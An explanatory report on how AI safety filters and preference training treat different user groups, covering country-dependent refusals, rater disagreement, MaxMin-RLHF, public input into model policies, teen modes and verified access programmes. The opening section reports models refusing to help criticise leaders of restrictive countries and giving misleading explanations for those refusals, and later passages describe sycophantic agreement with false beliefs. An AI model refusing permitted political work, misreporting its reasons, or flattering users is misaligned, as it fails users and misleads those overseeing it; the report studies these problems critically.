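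The models' explanations for refusing were often unhelpful. Gemini 3 Pro refused on the grounds that the content would break Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Other replies cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, though the same model had just criticised leaders of freer countries. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal is not reliable evidence of the cause.

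The Board could not determine the cause. Training text from restrictive countries may contain little open criticism of their leaders. Raters or written policies may have taught the models to avoid legal risk, or a company may have deliberately restricted the answers. A more sympathetic explanation is concern for the user's safety, since models that advised against protesting in restrictive countries often mentioned danger to the user rather than any approval of the government. That concern is reasonable for someone in Riyadh, but the requests came from Australia.

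The test used a small number of prompts, and the Board did not intend it to judge any particular model. The gap appeared when users asked for help producing political material. There was no significant difference in how often models refused to give an opinion about the two kinds of government.

### What a better category or rating task could catch

Companies could find some of these harms by improving the tools they already have, but others depend on facts that are in neither the request nor the response.

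| Harm | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a checkable false belief | Raters who check the facts before comparing answers |
| Refusals that differ by country | The same request with only the country changed |
| Worse answers for a stated background | The same question with different user profiles |
| Distress spread over many messages | A score for the whole conversation, or several |
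| Diet advice to someone who hides an illness | Knowledge of the user's health |
| Flattery that leads to a bad decision | Knowledge of what the user did afterwards |

A company can run the tests in the first three rows before it releases a model, without any information about real users. It can pay raters to verify a claim, or show them the answers to two matched requests side by side and ask whether the difference is justified. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, and the models in the Oversight Board's study still refused unevenly a year later. This suggests that companies could have found these problems but had not looked carefully enough.

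A filter that scores whole conversations could catch more of the distress in the fourth row, but it would reduce privacy somewhat. To catch the harms in the last two rows, a company would have to follow users over weeks, as OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did in a randomised trial on wellbeing. Better definitions and more careful raters would not be enough, because a rater who has never met the user cannot know about a hidden illness, and nobody knows how a decision will turn out when the user presses the thumbs-up button.

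Giving the model more information about the user would help with some of this, but it can also cause harm. Stored memories sometimes made GPT-4o more sycophantic, and in Wang and colleagues' experiment a stated body size changed how well the models protected people. *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that a chat model that remembers a user's harmless past conversations may treat a plainly harmful request as legitimate. For example, a history of friendly chats about chemistry could make a request for something dangerous look like schoolwork.

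## Can the tools be adapted to different groups?

When raters disagree, ordinary fine-tuning can turn a modest majority into a nearly fixed habit. In the earlier example, 60 percent of raters favoured a short, direct answer A and 40 percent favoured a longer, more cautious answer B, and the tuned model gave A about 96 percent of the time. For simplicity, suppose that everyone in the larger group always wants A and everyone in the smaller group always wants B. Users then get the answer they favour

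0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.04 = 0.59

or 59 percent of the time on average, but the smaller group gets it only 4 percent of the time.

| How the model chooses | Larger group | Smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives A 96% of the time | 96% | 4% | 59% |
| Gives A half of the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Identifies the user's group correctly 80% of the time | 80% | 80% | 80% |

An even split between the two answers treats the groups equally but lowers the average. No fixed mix can raise it above 60 percent. To do better, the company must either find an answer that suits both groups or learn which group a user belongs to.

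The 80 percent in the table assumes that the model recognises both groups equally well. If its training data includes more examples from the larger group, it might correctly recognise 90 percent of that group and only 50 percent of the smaller one. The average would still be 74 percent, but the smaller group would do no better than under an even split.

### Varied raters need varied answers

Hiring a wider range of raters achieves little if the responses they compare are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If all four replies shown to raters are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best of those, and the reward model gets no evidence that some people prefer a religious reply.

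To see how often this happens, the researchers, most of them at Meta, compared people's choices with what models write. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population by age, gender, education and region. Each person picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday requests. One was a Llama model's usual response, and the researchers selected the other three to express different values. Most sets contrasted either tradition and religion with secular reasoning, or economic and physical security with self-expression.

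In every country, a substantial share of people favoured each combination of these values. When writing in English, the 21 language models tested almost always gave secular responses that favoured self-expression. These responses matched only 41 percent of the human preference scores. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards tradition and security.

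Developers usually collect responses for comparison by sampling a model several times independently. On average, only 15 percent of sets of four responses collected this way contained a traditional response, and 30 percent contained one that put security first. Making the sampling more random did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values." Because the model wrote all four together, it could avoid repeating itself. The share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60 percent, and the share with one that put security first rose to 53 percent.

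The researchers then used a judge based on GPT-4o to simulate a rater who always preferred one of the four values, and they fine-tuned Llama models on its choices. With independently sampled responses, the tuned models expressed the chosen value better than the original models in only about half of comparisons, close to chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the varied sets, they did so in about 70 to 90 percent. Because the same judge picked the preferred responses and graded the results, the experiment shows that varied responses make a preference easier to learn, but not that people in Brazil or India liked the tuned models more.

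Zhang and colleagues used varied sets to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The comparisons Anthropic published in 2022 came from 115 raters and were all in English. Community Alignment's raters also explained 44 percent of their choices, which could help a developer tell whether they disliked the advice or its tone. But the raters all found the work through a data-labelling platform, and only 2,215 of them belong to the subsets that the researchers balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

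### Keeping the disagreement

Recruiting varied raters also makes little difference if the company then reduces their judgements to a majority vote. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment, so a developer can see whether a 60 percent majority reflects careless rating or two groups that consistently disagree. Collecting repeated judgements means labelling fewer texts, since 30,000 judgements can cover 30,000 texts once or 3,000 texts ten times.

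Filters can also learn from individual raters' labels. In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2022), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a classifier with a shared core and a separate output for each rater. It predicted the majority label as well as or better than a classifier trained only on majority labels, and the spread of its outputs showed which texts people were likely to disagree about. A product could send those texts to a human reviewer instead of blocking them.

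*Jury Learning* (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicts how each individual rater would label a text, which lets the developer choose the make-up of an imaginary jury. For a post with a reclaimed slur, the developer might require that half the jurors belong to the group the slur targets. In the study, juries chosen by moderators of online communities changed 14 percent of the classifier's decisions. Someone still has to choose the jury, but people can dispute that choice more easily when it is stated than when it is hidden in the labels.

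### Protecting the worst-served group

A chat model has to write a response, so predicting the disagreement is not enough. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose training it to do as well as possible for whichever group it serves worst. The method does not need to know anyone's age or ethnicity, because it forms groups from the raters' choices:

1. The developer starts with several reward models.
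2. The system assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's comparisons.
3. It retrains each reward model on its own raters, and repeats the assignment until the groups settle.
4. During reinforcement learning, the system repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average reward and updates the chat model to raise it.

For each group's reward model, the system multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to a rater's actual choices, then assigns the rater to the group with the highest product. If one model gave a rater's three choices probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the product is 0.22. If another gave them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, the product is 0.34, so the rater joins the second model's group.

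With *r*<sub>*u*</sub> as the reward model for group *u*, the chat model *p* should maximise

min over *u* of { average of *r*<sub>*u*</sub>(*x*, *y*) } − β · KL(*p*, *p*<sub>0</sub>)

where the last term is the usual KL penalty. Ordinary RLHF has a single *r* in place of the minimum.

Chakraborty and colleagues first showed how badly a single reward model serves a minority. They had GPT-4 imitate two groups of users with different preferences and varied the groups' relative sizes. They then measured the share of each group's choices that the reward model predicted correctly.

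| Ratio of first group to second | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

A ratio of two to one was enough to make the model's predictions for the second group slightly worse than a coin toss.

The researchers then trained chat models for three such pairs of groups. Each cell below shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's response over the original model's, judging first by the first group's preferences and then by the second's.

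| Pair of groups | One reward model, 10 to 1 | One reward model, 1 to 1 | MaxMin-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | 55.1%, 45.1% | 56.0%, 52.0% | 57.5%, 60.0% |
| Second pair | 54.0%, 46.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% |
| Third pair | 56.0%, 45.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% | 57.8%, 55.6% |

Compared with a single reward model trained on a 10-to-1 mix of the two groups, MaxMin-RLHF raised the second group's score by 10 to 15 points without lowering the first group's. But its reward models were apparently trained on equal numbers from each group. The column for an even mix is therefore the fairer comparison, and it suggests that between half and four-fifths of the second group's gain came from balancing the raters. Each figure is based on about 50 prompts, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance.

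Both groups could gain because some responses suited both. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, 80 percent of the simulated raters wanted positive text and 20 percent wanted short text. The ordinary method produced long positive text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was positive and short. With answers A and B, which allow no compromise, the same rule would lead to a roughly even split, taking 46 points from the larger group and giving them to the smaller.

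The rule also needs a common scale for the groups' rewards. Adding 100 to every score from one group's reward model would change none of its predictions, but that group would never count as the worst served. Developers therefore have to decide what counts as equal treatment before the system can identify the worst-served group. A tiny group that no response satisfies could also dominate the training. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing aims can make training unstable and that using several reward models takes much more computation than using one.

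### A reward that depends on the user

A company can let the reward depend on the user instead of looking for one model that everybody can tolerate. The reward model computes *r*(*x*, *y*, *u*), where *u* is information about the person, such as a stated preference or a record of earlier choices. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar et al., 2024) describes one version. A small network turns a few of a user's comparisons into a list of numbers, and the reward model uses the list to score responses for that user.

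To estimate how many comparisons this takes, suppose that each choice points to the user's true group 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that the model assigns the user to the group that most choices point to.

| Choices seen | Group identified correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 3 | 78% |
| 5 | 84% |

A handful of choices would therefore be enough to reach the 80 percent in the opening example. Real choices are harder to generalize from, because a person's taste in recipes reveals little about how they want to hear bad medical news. Researchers need many choices per person to test such methods. The typical rater in Community Alignment completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in the PRISM dataset.

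### Public input into written policies

Companies can also ask the public what rules a model should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chat model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers favoured statements that both groups supported.

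They measured this support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose one group makes up 60 percent of participants and the other 40 percent. If 95 percent of the larger group and 30 percent of the smaller group agree with one statement, and 68 percent of both groups agree with another, the first statement wins a simple vote by 69 to 68 percent. Multiplying the rates gives 0.29 for the first statement and 0.46 for the second, so the second wins clearly.

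About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Anthropic trained one model on each constitution. The model trained on the public version showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a stereotype test, and the two models did about equally well in mathematics and language understanding. But the method left out statements that divided the groups, such as those on whether a model should put the common good ahead of individual rights. The trained model still has to answer questions on which those values conflict, with little guidance from the public constitution.

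OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a similar experiment with its Model Spec, the written policy for its chat models. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four responses to each one. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and participants agreed with it about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

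OpenAI turned some of these disagreements into changes to the Model Spec, postponed others and rejected the rest. It considered only preferences that participants broadly shared, and left disagreements between participants for later research. One group could therefore be poorly served even though average agreement was 80 percent. The average would still be 80 percent if four-fifths of participants agreed with the Model Spec 88 percent of the time and the other fifth only 48 percent.

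Participants also had limited control over the result. OpenAI chose the prompts, required participants to read English and did not check the final wording with them. It drafted changes in two ways, one automated and one led by a researcher who read participants' comments. The researcher inferred that people would want the model to notice indirect hints of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But reading comments this way becomes impractical as the number of participants grows.

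Any rule for combining votes favours some outcomes over others. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule deliberately, using social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. They discuss properties a rule can have, such as independence of clones, where adding a near copy of an option does not change which kind of option wins.

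An ordinary reward model lacks this property. In the earlier Borda count example, B overtook A only because the comparisons included a third response, C, which everyone ranked below B. C could be a slightly worse copy of B, so a company that samples several similar responses could change the winner by accident. Some voting rules resist clones, but they would choose A here, so they would not help the smaller group.

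### Settings for teenagers and for businesses

Companies already give different users different versions of their products, most visibly by age. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI introduces age prediction for ChatGPT safety controls* (2026) reports that in January OpenAI began estimating which accounts belong to people under 18. OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August. According to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically places users in this version if they give an age between 13 and 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

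The teen version of ChatGPT must not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. If a pupil seems to want a finished assignment, it can offer step-by-step help instead. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in a limited number of dangerous situations, now including signs of an eating disorder. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* reports that the product also handles unhealthy dieting and extreme beauty standards more cautiously.

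Diet advice that suits most adults can harm people with certain illnesses. Stricter rules for teenagers partly address this, because the product can apply them to every teenager without knowing who is ill, but they don't protect a 30-year-old with the same illness.

OpenAI acknowledges that its age estimates can be wrong, but its launch announcement gives no error rate. Even a fairly accurate system could misplace many adults. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and the system recognises 90 percent of them but mistakes 5 percent of adults for minors. It would leave 10 teenagers in the adult version and place 90 in the teen version, along with 45 adults, who would make up a third of the users there.

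According to TestingCatalog, an adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager can regain full access through a selfie check run by an outside company, Persona. For many people this takes a minute, but it is a real burden for those who do not want to give a company a picture of their face. The burden would also be uneven if the system misjudged some adults more often, such as teachers who discuss school assignments all day. OpenAI now publishes tests of how its models handle sensitive subjects with teenagers. If it also published the age predictor's false positive rate for each user group, the results would show which adults are most affected.

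A business that builds on a chat model can adapt the filter to its users. *Shieldstral* describes one filter that accepts a written policy, and gives the example of content that is appropriate in a cybersecurity research tool but deeply harmful on a mental health platform. The filter's developers also trained it on instructions with strict, moderate and lenient standards, so a business can ask for a lower tolerance as well as different rules. The adjustment applies to everyone who uses the product, so if a school chooses a strict setting to protect pupils, a history teacher preparing a lesson on genocide gets the same filter.

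### Verified professionals

Professionals whose work resembles misuse need a different kind of setting. Changes to Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026 helped patients and students but still excluded professional biologists. For them, Anthropic has the Life Sciences Verification Program, which it describes as giving life science professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that are "more permissive for biology-related work". A similar programme covers security teams, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that vetted organisations get that model through these programmes.

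Verification lowers the probability that a request from an accepted user is malicious. In the earlier example, a company should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being malicious. If one in 100,000 people who ask about a certain virus technique means harm, the company should block them all. But if verification rejects 99 percent of malicious applicants and accepts 90 percent of honest ones, only about one in nine million accepted applicants is malicious, and the filter can let their requests through.

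The 10 percent of honest applicants who are turned away remain blocked, and some people may never be eligible to apply. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can greatly hinder some researchers with beneficial aims, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions with service agreements. OpenAI also considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. A large drug company can meet these conditions much more easily than an independent scientist or a small university laboratory, even if all of them would use the answers responsibly.

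### How far should a product adapt?

Adapting to a group requires knowing or guessing who belongs to it, which can intrude on privacy, and guesses can turn into stereotypes. In the DIVE study of images, a rater's gender or ethnicity predicted that person's judgement only slightly better than chance, so a model that relied on such traits would often treat people wrongly. Settings that people can see and change, or their own past choices, are safer to use. But past choices can still reveal private traits. If a user consistently picks religious replies, the company has effectively recorded that person's religion, even if the data isn't labelled that way.

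Personalisation can also reinforce a user's mistakes. In the earlier example of sycophancy, raters' mild preference for agreement raised a model's rate of agreeing with a false belief from 20 to 36 percent at β = 0.5. If a company trained a personal reward model for someone who prefers agreement 90 percent of the time, the same calculation would give a rate of 95 percent.

Companies can reduce this risk by letting users' preferences change an answer's tone, length, reading level and religious framing, but not its facts. A Muslim with diabetes who asks about fasting during Ramadan may want an answer that takes the religious duty seriously, but needs the same warning about low blood sugar as a secular user with diabetes who asks about intermittent fasting. Deciding what to keep fixed is harder when people disagree about whether something is a fact, as they often do about history or politics.

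Members of the same group also disagree with each other. When researchers asked members of targeted groups about posts containing slurs, their judgements differed widely, so no single setting for "the gay community" or "Black users" could match all its members' views. Grouping people by their choices, as MaxMin-RLHF does, avoids treating everyone who shares a trait alike. But dividing people into more groups leaves less data for each. Splitting Community Alignment's 3,603 raters into fifty equal groups would leave about 72 in each.

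Some limits should apply whatever a user prefers. Without exceptions, a rule that protected the worst-served group would first help people who want instructions for a bomb, because every current product serves them badly. In *Personalisation within bounds* (2023), Kirk, who later led the PRISM study, and three co-authors propose three tiers of rules. Governments and international bodies set restrictions that nobody can switch off, companies add their own requirements, and users adjust what remains. They also warn that personalisation could increase polarisation and give better service to people who can pay for it.

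The framework separates the choice of tone from that of safety limits, but it doesn't specify which restrictions belong in the top tier. If companies put each country's laws in that tier, the model will, by design, refuse to help a Thai user who wants to criticise the king. If they leave such laws out, they may have to break the law in Thailand or withdraw the product, which would leave that user with no model.
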